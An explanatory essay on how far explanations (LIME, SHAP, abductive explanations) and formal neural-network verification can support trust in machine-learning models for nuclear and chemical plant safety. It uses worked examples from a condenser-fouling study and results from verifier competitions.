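# Verifying explanations and trustworthiness of machine learning in safety-related plant systems

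## Learned models in plants and the claims made for them

Nuclear power stations, refineries and chemical works continuously record temperatures, pressures, flows and motor currents, and staff and machines act on these measurements. For most of the industry's history, engineers wrote the programs that interpret them by hand. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data instead. Its developers typically collect past readings, label each as coming from a faulty or a healthy machine, and use a training procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Plants have begun to use such models to spot failing pumps, and developers propose them for inspecting welds and advising operators.

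An engineer can read a written rule and see why it raised an alarm, but nobody can do that with a model made of a few thousand fitted numbers. Suppliers and researchers therefore offer assurances that the model is explainable and trustworthy. Each of these words covers several claims, and evidence for one claim often does not support another. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the model does in the plant.

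### Control, protection and monitoring

Control systems continuously keep the process where the operators want it. For example, a level controller on a tank opens a valve when the level drops and closes it when the level rises. Protection systems do nothing until the process leaves its safe range, then shut down the reactor, start emergency cooling or close off a pipe. Monitoring systems display and record data and give warnings, and a person decides what to do.

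*RIL-1101*, a research letter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how control in a nuclear plant keeps the process within acceptable limits, while safety equipment senses plant conditions and acts before the process passes a limiting setting. The safety equipment consists of redundant, independent components that are electrically isolated and physically distant from each other. Protection is kept separate from control because it often has to respond to a control fault. If both depend on one sensor, the fault that causes the problem also disables the response. NRC reviewers therefore apply a design criterion on this separation to protection systems. For most small non-power facilities, NRC guidance accepts designs without this separation because the possible harm to the public is small.

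Process plants use the same logic under different names. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* explains that a trip detects when the process has passed a set point and brings the equipment to a safe state. An interlock blocks an operator or a controller from taking an action that could create a hazard.

### What "safety-related" means

The term "safety-related" has a legal meaning in the United States and nearly the opposite meaning at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many national regulators draw on.

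The US rule, in eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, covers the structures, systems and components that must keep working during and after a design basis event, meaning an upset or accident the designers had to plan for. They must do so to keep the boundary holding the reactor's coolant intact, to ensure the reactor can shut down and stay shut down, or to ensure the plant can prevent or limit accidents with significant radiation doses off the site. In the IAEA glossary, a "safety system" is equipment that shuts the reactor down, removes its residual heat or limits the consequences of an accident, and a "safety related item" is something important to safety that is *not* part of a safety system.

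Baroni, Borsoi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of “Safety Related” and “Important to Safety” terminology for safety classification*, set the vocabularies side by side:

| | Equipment that shuts the plant down or limits an accident | Other equipment important to safety | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules | Safety-related | Non-safety-related | Non-safety-related |
| IAEA | Safety system | Safety related | Not important to safety |

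The reversal is not perfect. The IAEA glossary gives the reactor coolant system as an example of something that is important to safety but is not a safety system, whereas the coolant boundary comes first on the US list. Still, when a vendor promises a US utility that a diagnostic model is "non-safety-related", the IAEA might call the same model safety related.

A safety-related valve may also cost 50 times as much as a similar valve without the label, according to an NRC comparison cited by Baroni and colleagues. They complain that US rules lack a name for the middle category, but two US rules do supply one for their own purposes. eCFR's *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* has a class for non-safety-related equipment with safety-significant functions, and NRC's *10 CFR Part 53*, an optional licensing framework for commercial nuclear plants,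 has "non-safety-related but safety-significant". A learned model that advises staff would probably fall into that middle category or below it.

The process industry uses "safety-related" in a sense closer to the US one. The international standard IEC 61508 uses "safety-related systems" in its title to mean systems that carry out safety functions, such as trips, and grades them by how reliable they must be (the safety integrity levels). From here on, "safety-related" is used broadly, for anything a plant relies on for its safety, whichever class a regulator would choose.

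### From paperwork to automatic action

Andreas Bye, of the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, sorts the uses of AI by their relation to the control loop. He defines the loop as every function that directly changes the state of the plant in real time, including those performed by human operators. The further a model is from this loop, the more time people have to catch its mistakes.

Processing paperwork is the use furthest from plant control. Engineers search and sort years of event reports with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) sees no regulatory concern in this, because the output only adds to what the engineers already had. That seems slightly generous. If staff stop reading the reports themselves, they won't catch a warning sign that the search missed, although they have weeks or months in which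 to do so.

Learned models can also support maintenance. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of model trained to diagnose fouling at the Salem nuclear plant, which takes its cooling water from a river. Grass and debris clog the waterboxes that feed the plant's condenser. During one such episode in July 2018, the current drawn by a pump motor rose from 231 to 245 amps, and the temperature rise of the water across the waterbox increased from 14 to 16 °F. Cleaning in August restored 30 to 40 megawatts of output. If a model misses fouling, the plant loses power it could have sold, while a false alarm sends a crew to clean a waterbox that doesn't need it.

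Maintenance errors can also go unnoticed. A model that classifies a drifting sensor as healthy leaves a faulty instrument in place. If that instrument feeds a protection channel, the error may become apparent only when the channel has to act. Risk analysts call such latent faults type A failures, and Bye considers them a hidden link between off-line work and on-line safety.

When a model advises operators in the control room, there are only minutes to correct an error. The model might filter the flood of alarms that follows a disturbance, propose a diagnosis or select the right procedure. The operator may follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and either can make the event worse. Even a correct filter does harm if it hides an alarm that would have changed the operator's mind.

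In automatic control, a model's output acts on the plant without human review. Bye describes a learned controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller was inadequate, and reports that it worked perfectly once trained. He would accept something similar in a nuclear plant only if it were confined to one use, with few inputs and outputs, and thoroughly tested for that use. A failure would then disturb the process and require the protection system to act, which is tolerable as long as the protection system shares nothing with the model.

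When a protection system fails to act, only the remaining barriers can limit the accident. An unnecessary action shuts down a healthy plant, which costs money. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes an unnecessary shutdown in conventional equipment, where the failure of one controller out of three stopped a turbine. Bye judges that AI is not ready for the safety loop, but he does not rule out designs in which the safety claim rests on conventional equipment working in parallel with the model. Such designs apply defence in depth, which Part 53 defines as independent layers arranged so that the plant does not rely exclusively on any one of them.

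A tool can move along this scale without anyone changing its code. If a plant connects the event-report search to a screen in the control room, the search becomes a source of advice to operators, and Bye thinks regulators should treat it as such. He also says that an AI engineer may be pleased with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million (he does not say per hour or per demand).

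### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a product meets its stated specification. The IAEA glossary describes it as determining whether quality or performance is "as stated, as intended or as required". Validation checks that the product does what its users and setting require.

Suppose the specification for the Salem fouling model required at least 85% of diagnoses to be correct for a pump left out of the training data. Verifying this would mean running the model on such a pump and counting the correct diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues did this kind of test with one model, training it on 13,768 samples from the other pumps and testing it on 1,566 samples from pump 13B. It got 89.3% right, which would meet the hypothetical specification.

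Validation would test whether the model warns the maintenance analysts early enough to schedule a cleaning they would otherwise have scheduled too late. The 89.3% figure does not show this, because the researchers took their fault dates from work orders and log entries, which record fouling that the staff had already recognised. A model could score well on those cases without ever detecting fouling before the staff did.

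Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a narrower sense, which causes confusion. Their validation set is data held out during training and used to tune the model. Agarwal and colleagues held out 20% of their training data for this purpose. A supplier who writes that a model "has been validated" may mean only that it was tuned using held-out data.

Bye argues that the requirements on verification and validation should stay the same whatever technology a system uses. This seems reasonable, but the requirements are harder to meet with a fitted model than with a written program. A reviewer can trace each requirement for a program to the lines that carry it out, whereas a fitted model has no such lines, so a test mostly shows how it behaves on the test data. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering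 Applications*, list five reasons why a model's predictions may be inaccurate: noise in the training data, gaps in what the data cover, use outside the range of the data, a structure too simple or too complex for the problem, and randomness in training. These usually cannot be measured separately.

The Salem results show how much the choice of test data can matter. When the team divided its records into four periods and held each one back in turn, one type of model was between 82.5% and 92.3% accurate on the period held back.

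### How LIME and SHAP work

Most explanations offered for such models are feature attributions, which assign each input a number for its contribution to a single output. Agarwal and colleagues used LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a learned model's output for a single reading. It generates many random variations of the reading, such as a slightly higher temperature or a slightly lower current, and runs the learned model on each. It then fits a much simpler model, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, to the outputs, counting variations close to the original reading more heavily and penalising complexity. The simple model's weights are the explanation. One Salem reading was classed by the learned model as fouled with 82% confidence. In LIME's explanation, the water's temperature rise and two bearing temperatures counted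 towards fouling, while the motor current and the winding temperature counted against it.

The method is easy to apply because it doesn't require access to the learned model's internals. However, it explains a weighted sum that approximates the model near the reading, not the model itself. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the reading, no weighted sum will fit it well, a limitation that Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The user must also choose how large a range around the reading to cover, and a different range or a new set of random variations can change the weights.

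SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) starts from a requirement that the shares add up:

f(x) = E[f(x)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

The left side, f(x), is the model's output for the reading x. E[f(x)] is its average output, which is the best guess without a reading. Each φ (phi) is the contribution of one of the M inputs, positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For a reading from pump 13B in February 2018, the Salem model's output was 1.80 against an average of 0.504, so the contributions of its five inputs had to sum to about 1.30.

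Many sets of numbers would satisfy that equation. SHAP picks one with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players. Reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output moves as each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The factorial factor is the fraction of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

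An example with two sensors is enough to show how it works. Suppose an alarm score is 0.2 when neither reading is known, 0.5 when only the temperature is known, 0.3 when only the motor current is known, and 0.9 when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Temperature adds | Current adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Current first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
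| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The shares sum to 0.7, which equals the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A cruder method, which removes one sensor at a time from the full set and records the drop, would give 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1.0, more than the actual rise.

The temperature alone accounts for 0.3 of the rise, and the current alone for 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both readings are present. The Shapley rule divides it equally between them, but this is a convention of the method and does not reflect how the pump works. An engineer who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 cannot tell that nearly half of the alarm came from the combination, which may well be what matters for the diagnosis.

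"Not known" also has to be defined, because most models cannot run with a missing value. The software fills the gap with values from past data. If it does so without accounting for how the sensor readings vary together, it will give the model combinations that have never occurred in the plant, such as a July bearing temperature on a January day. Five inputs make 32 combinations, but thirty make more than a billion, which is impractical to calculate exactly, so software usually approximates.

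### Four claims in one word

When a chart of such numbers appears beside an alarm and the model is called explainable, a buyer may take this to mean any of four things. The first is that the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the model reached its output. The second is that it is true of the plant, meaning the inputs it singles out bear on the fault. The third is that it is stable, meaning a trivial change in the readings barely changes it. The fourth is that it helps the user make better decisions. Checking the first requires the model, checking the second requires the plant, and checking the fourth requires people.

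In LIME's explanations of the Salem models, a low reading of one bearing temperature counted as evidence of fouling. The models seemed to use this input, since adding it to the temperature rise and the motor current raised the test accuracy of one model from 80.1% to 85.5%. Yet the reading mostly followed the weather, and fouling was more common in winter. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the season. If they are right, the explanation is faithful to the models but wrong about the physics, because cooling the bearing would not foul the waterbox with grass. The season would also stop being a useful predictor in a mild winter, or on a river where fouling follows a different seasonal pattern.

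In the opposite case, a text generator attached to the same model could write, for every alarm, that debris has blocked the condenser tubes and so the water heats up more. This would be correct as an account of fouling but false as an account of a model that relied on the time of year, and a maintenance engineer would find it entirely convincing. An explanation that convinces an expert is plausible, whether or not it is faithful to the model, and experts who review explanations by eye are mostly judging plausibility. An engineer might also reject the SHAP chart as wrong, even though it describes the model accurately. Salem's engineers regard motor current as a major sign of fouling, but SHAP gave it a small share because the current rises in some episodes and falls in others.

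Stability is easy to achieve on its own. A program that prints the same ranking for every alarm is perfectly stable but explains nothing. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly, because many models contain thresholds, and when a tenth of a degree carries a reading across one, the basis for the model's output changes.

The choice of explanation method can also change how inputs are ranked. On the Salem data, SHAP and LIME both ranked the temperature rise first for the two models compared, but SHAP ranked the bearing temperature second and LIME the motor current. LIME's margin for the motor current was narrow in one model (0.109 against 0.105) and wide in the other (0.122 against 0.072). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods calculate importance. This is reasonable, since SHAP divides a prediction's departure from the average among the inputs,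 while LIME fits a simple model around a particular reading. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete without a statement of what it is faithful about.

An explanation can be faithful, true and stable and still not help the user. The chart shows that the temperature rise is high, but the analyst already knows this from watching it climb on the trend display since Tuesday. A wrong explanation may help by luck, if it leads someone to check a gauge and so discover the debris.

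Bye is most concerned with the user's side. He borrows Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between transparency that shows how an automated system works and transparency that shows its function and the grounds for its conclusions. He does not expect AI to provide the first kind but thinks the second may be achievable. However, if the grounds do not come from the system's workings, they must come from somewhere else. Agarwal and colleagues wanted their model's explanation to closely match what a human analyst would say if questioned. That is a sensible aim for a display, but it favors plausible explanations, and a developer who pursues it far enough could end up with the text generator described above.

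### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, and a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on the system for a stated use. Bye observes that engineers who build AI often say "trust" when they mean that the answers are reliable, and he would prefer that they say "trustworthiness".

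The goal in a plant is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's actual reliability. Agarwal and colleagues take the idea from Lee and See, who divide trust in automation into three parts: how well the automation performs, how it operates, and what it is for. Accidents can happen when operators trust a system too much and follow its bad advice, or trust it too little and ignore its good advice.

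The words "for a stated use" matter as much as the rest of the definition. A fouling model may deserve reliance at Salem for prompting the maintenance desk when river conditions are like those in its training data. That would not justify relying on it at a plant that draws its water from the sea, or letting it start and stop pumps.

The distinction also matters when a supplier reports, as is common, that users trusted the model more after seeing its explanations. This result measures the users' attitude, not the model's quality. If the model was poor, a good explanation should have made them trust it less.

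## What can be proved about explanations and models

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody would think to test. The test on pump 13B shows how one Salem fouling model handled 1,566 samples, whereas a proof could cover every reading within a range. Researchers have proved results about explanation methods, individual explanations and the models themselves. The results about methods are mostly negative, and many concern SHAP, whose users often cite its mathematical basis as a reason to rely on it.

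### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule for dividing a payoff in 1953. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. For a learned model they read as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that change the output by the same amount, whichever other inputs are known, get equal shares.
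- Null player: an input that never changes the output, whichever other inputs are known, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The axioms only govern how to divide the payoff once someone has fixed what every group of players would earn. For a model, what each group would earn depends on which past data the software uses to fill in the unknown inputs.

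In the two-sensor alarm used earlier to explain SHAP, the temperature received a share of 0.45 and the motor current 0.25. Suppose the engineers instead use readings from a single winter to fill in for unknown values. The score becomes 0.4 with neither reading known, 0.5 with only the temperature and 0.6 with only the current, and stays at 0.9 with both. The temperature adds 0.1 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.2. The current's share, calculated the same way, is 0.3. The ranking of the two sensors has reversed, even though the model and the readings being explained are the same and both sets of shares satisfy every axiom.

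Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, point out that there is no proof that Shapley values capture any particular property related to explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the related argument that the game behind the method does not match the proposed uses of its results, and cautions against using the values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

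### Inferring a model's behaviour from attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that, without further assumptions, using a feature's attribution to predict how a change in that feature will affect the model's output may be no better than random guessing. For example, a contribution of +0.4 from the temperature rise to a fouling score does not establish that a further rise would increase the score, although an engineer would probably draw that conclusion.

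The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along the path from a baseline reading to the actual one.

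Two small models show why the theorem holds. Each has one input, the water's temperature rise, and an output that changes linearly between the points in the table.

| Temperature rise | 12 °F | 15 °F | 16 °F | 17 °F | 20 °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Output of model B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose the current reading is 16 °F and the background data consist of two past readings, 12 °F and 20 °F. Models A and B both average 0.2 on the background data and give 0.6 at 16 °F. With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both models, yet one more degree raises A's score and lowers B's. If both models gave 0.6 at 12 °F and at 20 °F, the attribution would be zero, even though each model's behaviour around 16 °F would be unchanged.

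The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues can give a model any attribution they like by changing its behaviour far from the reading, without changing its behaviour nearby. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

They state the result as a limit on any rule that decides, from the attribution alone, whether a model behaves like A or like B near the reading:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

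Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a model that behaves like A, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising one that behaves like B. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, and no rule based on the attribution can exceed that.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the reading, and that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the engineer. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the reading with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of ordinary size.

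This is a worst-case result, so it does not show whether trained models are as misleading as A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived cases. For random one-input models of the form axⁿ − x, and background data that meet a condition on their average, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's slope at least a quarter of the time. Their experiments on trained networks support the same conclusion.

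The theorem doesn't apply to some uses. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, an engineer can recover each weight from the attributions. If the question concerns only a tiny change in one reading, the engineer can answer it from the model's slope at that reading. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete in this sense but has the weaknesses described earlier.

The most useful way around this problem is to test the model directly. An engineer who wants to know what it would do at 17 °F can change that one input and run it again. Trying 20 values for each of five inputs, one input at a time, takes 100 runs, which a computer would usually finish in well under a second. A plant that can run the model seems to have little reason to infer the answer from a chart.

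### Sensors that move together

Readings from many plant sensors rise and fall together, such as those from the inner and outer temperature sensors on a bearing. Training may then produce two equally accurate models, one that relies mainly on the inner sensor and one that relies mainly on the outer. Statisticians call this the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

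*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Here "stable" means that equally good models get the same ranking, and "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense. A faithful ranking has to put the inner sensor first for one model and the outer sensor first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked.

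For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two inputs with correlation ρ. If two sensors had a correlation of 0.9, one would get about five times the attribution of the other, though the paper also gives a version of the formula corrected against experiments.

Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has verified the proof, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Someone still has to establish that a given pair of plant sensors meets the premise. If it does, a supplier who retrains a model each year may find that the top two inputs swap ranks even though neither the plant nor the model's accuracy has changed. Reporting the two sensors as a group would be more honest than ranking them.

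### An irrelevant input with the largest share

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values on different grounds. They construct functions of yes-or-no inputs that are small enough for anyone to work out the exact Shapley values by hand. One has four inputs and could describe a check on a water tank.

Three switches on a tank close when the water is high enough. An alarm sounds if the plant is running and exactly one of the switches is open, because that suggests a faulty switch. The plant is now running, all three switches are closed, and the alarm is silent. The three closed switches are enough to guarantee that the alarm stays silent, whether or not the plant is running.

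Huang and Marques-Silva calculate the Shapley value of the running status by treating all 16 combinations of inputs as equally likely. The table gives the average alarm output for each number of switches already known to be closed.

| Switches known to be closed | Running status unknown | Known to be running | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
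| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the inputs are added in random order, the running status is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three switches, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, about 0.17. Each switch has a value of −0.12. The running status is the only input that has no effect on the outcome, yet it has the largest value, and an operator who followed the ranking would look at it first.

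SHAP's defenders can reply that 0.17 is correct for someone who doesn't yet know the position of every switch. That person should expect an alarm more often on learning that the plant is running, and the Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge. The null player axiom gives zero only to an input that adds nothing in any of these states. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that people do not read the numbers this way. They quote earlier work on Shapley explanations stating that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained.

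A defender can also object to treating all combinations as equally likely, since a real tank doesn't have half its switches open. If each switch is closed 99% of the time and the plant runs 90% of the time, all independently, the same calculation gives about 0.0015 for the running status and −0.009 for each switch. The switches now rank above the running status, as they should. But the running status is irrelevant and still gets a nonzero score, so the objection weakens the example without refuting it. The change in ranking again shows how much the scores depend on the background data.

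Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four up, but they prove little about how common they are. With four inputs, their general lower bound guarantees only one function, out of 65,536 possible, in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one. They call their bounds loose and expect the true number to be significant. The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of a companion paper.

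### Explanations that carry a proof

The same researchers favour a kind of explanation whose correctness a computer can prove. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call it an abductive explanation. It is a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever the other inputs do, and from which nobody can remove an input without losing that guarantee. For a model κ, a reading v and a set of inputs X, the guarantee is:

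for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

To find such a set, a program starts with all the inputs and tries to release them one at a time. In the tank example, it might begin with the running status. When all three switches are closed, there is no alarm whether or not the plant is running, so the program can release that input. It then tries the first switch, but has to keep it because the alarm would sound if that switch were open and the plant were running. It keeps the other two switches for the same reason. The resulting rule is that there is no alarm if all three switches are closed.

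Finding an explanation this way takes one check per input, so a model with 30 inputs needs 30 checks, whereas exact Shapley values require about a billion combinations. The order of the checks can affect which explanation is found, because a prediction can have several. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a three-input function that could describe a selector choosing which of two channels drives an alarm. If the selector is set to channel A and both channels are signalling, either "the selector is on A and A is signalling" or "A and B are both signalling" explains the alarm. The selector's exact Shapley value is zero, even though the selector is part of the first explanation.

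Listing every explanation can take time exponential in the number of inputs. Computer scientists believe that even checking whether a given input appears in any explanation is, in general, harder than solving NP-complete problems. This check is easy for decision trees, which is a reason to prefer them where they are accurate enough.

With sensor readings, hardly any inputs can be released from the explanation if they may then take any value at all, because some absurd combination will usually change the output. VeriX, a tool for neural networks that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, lets released inputs move only within a chosen distance of their present values. It releases an input if a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) shows that the output can't change while that input and all those already released stay within that distance. It starts with the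 inputs to which the output is least sensitive, which tends to leave a shorter explanation. A smaller distance also shortens the explanation but weakens the guarantee.

The time needed for an explanation depends on how long the verifier takes to answer each question. An annual competition for verifiers gives a rough idea. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of machine-maintenance networks with 400 to 800 inputs. The organisers allowed six hours in total for 62 questions about them, or nearly six minutes each. At that rate, an explanation that needed one question for each of 400 inputs could take up to 39 hours, too long for someone responding to an alarm. With five inputs, as at Salem, the limit would be under half an hour.

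A proof of this kind shows whether the explanation is faithful to the model within the chosen distance, but not whether it is true of the plant. The explanation also does not show how much each input matters, so if it lists four of five inputs, the analyst learns little about where to look.

### Proving limits on a network's output

A verifier can also prove properties of a network without explaining any single output. It takes a network, a range for each input and a property the output should have, then tries to prove that the property holds for all inputs within those ranges or to find a counterexample.

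The simplest method is to push the ranges through the network one neuron at a time. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually applies a simple function to the result. The commonest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3:

- 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- 2a − b is smallest when a is smallest and b largest: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
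- 2a − b is largest when a is largest and b smallest: 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
- Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them as they are.

This proves that the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every reading in the range, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many readings.

In larger networks, the method's bounds can become too loose. For example, we can add a second neuron, ReLU(2a + b), whose output lies between 0.9 and 1.5, and define the network's final output as the first neuron minus the second. Interval propagation subtracts the lowest value of the second neuron from the highest value of the first, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The output can never reach 0.2, because the first neuron is highest when a is 0.6 and the second is lowest when a is 0.4. The network meets a specification that requires the output to stay below 0.1, but this method cannot prove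 it.

Verifiers have two main remedies. The first is to split the range and treat each part separately. The upper limit falls to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when a is between 0.4 and 0.5, and to 1.1 − 1.1 = 0 when a is between 0.5 and 0.6, which proves the specification for the whole range. The second is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both neurons stay positive here, so the output is exactly (2a − b) − (2a + b) = −2b, which lies between −0.6 and −0.2.

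Verification is difficult when a neuron's weighted sum could be positive or negative, because ReLU behaves differently in each case. A verifier can treat the two cases separately, but 30 such neurons produce up to about a billion combinations. Good verifiers use approximate formulas to rule out most of these without examining each one.

### The scale of current verifiers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which had eight teams and 25 groups of problems. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 groups, with 553 networks and 3,618 questions. The tool α,β-CROWN came first in both years. It combines the two remedies above and runs on graphics processors.

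| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of learned controllers | 275 | 6 |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Power grid calculations | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| Machine maintenance | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The organisers set these sizes, and a tool scores nothing for a question it fails to decide in time. Many of the questions are also narrow. A typical one is whether any small change to the pixels of a single image could alter its classification. Proving that the classification is safe for that image does not settle the question for other images, so a large network's presence in the competition does not mean that anyone has verified its behaviour as a whole.

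None of the 30 groups lists a reactor or a chemical process as its application. The entries closest to plant control are the learned controllers in the first two rows, which are tiny. Their size need not rule out plant use. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, as many as the Salem model explained earlier, and Bye's conditions for a learned controller (one use, few inputs and outputs) describe the kind of network that verifiers handle best.

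A change in the competition's file format may matter more to plants than the size of the networks. The 2026 format can express properties that compare two runs of the same network, which the old format could not. The competition used it to test whether collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, meaning that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. A plant could similarly check whether a larger temperature rise ever lowers a fouling model's score. A verifier can settle this over a whole range, but an attribution cannot, as the example of models A and B showed. The new format also allows properties that involve two networks, so engineers could check that a retrained model stays close to the one it replaces.

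Some verifiers report a property as verified without proving it. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox, which came twelfth, can report that a property holds after a search finds no violation, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. Verifiers also have bugs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made the tool, which came thirteenth, produce invalid counterexamples. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include problems designed to test the verifiers themselves. An AI coding assistant produced most of vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. Vibecheck may well be sound, but anyone relying on its answers in a plant would have to show why it is.

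### From readings to the plant

For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers can specify the correct output in certain situations. For a fouling model, they would like to require that it report fouling whenever the waterbox is fouled. A verifier can't use that requirement, because it refers to the waterbox and the network receives only temperatures and currents. If engineers could define fouling exactly in terms of those readings, they could program the definition and would not need a learned model.

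*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aerospace, rail and car industries, lists "specifiability" as a challenge separate from verifiability. The usual substitute for a full specification is robustness, the property that small changes in the readings do not change the output. Robustness is worth having, since a diagnosis that changes with the last digit of a temperature is useless, but a verifier can prove just as easily that a wrong diagnosis is robust.

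Even with a good specification, the proof starts from sensor readings, which can be wrong. Suppose a in the first neuron above is a scaled temperature, and its sensor has drifted so that it shows 0.5 when the true value is 0.7. With b at 0.2, the neuron's output is 0.8. The proof is still valid, since the readings are inside the proven range and the output is inside the proven limits. But the true temperature would have given an output of 1.2, which is outside those limits.

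The plant may also move outside the range. This problem is easier, because a few lines of ordinary code can check each reading against its limits and trigger a warning when one falls outside them. The range then becomes part of the model's operating domain, and the plant needs a plan for what happens when it leaves that domain. Widening the range enough to avoid this tends to make the proof harder or the property false.

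When a neural network acts as a controller, its output affects its later inputs. A proof that a level controller never opens a valve beyond 80% does not establish that the tank won't overflow. Kaulen and colleagues distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns the network's output alone, from closed-loop verification, which follows the network and the system it controls over time. Closed-loop verification can address the overflow, but it needs equations for the tank, pump and valve, and the result is a proof about those equations. If the pump wears or a pipe partly blocks, the equations no longer describe the plant, and engineers can discover that only by measuring the plant.

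A proof about a network may also fail to hold for the installed program, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the program rounds at every step, and the order of the calculations can affect the result. Until 2026 the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated a specification. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and the judges could in principle accept both. Under the new rules the input has to meet the specification exactly, but borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware that run the network. Delseny and colleagues leave such implementation questions aside but acknowledge that they raise concerns. A plant would need either a verifier that accounts for rounding or a specification with enough margin that rounding cannot matter. The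 developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim that it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors.

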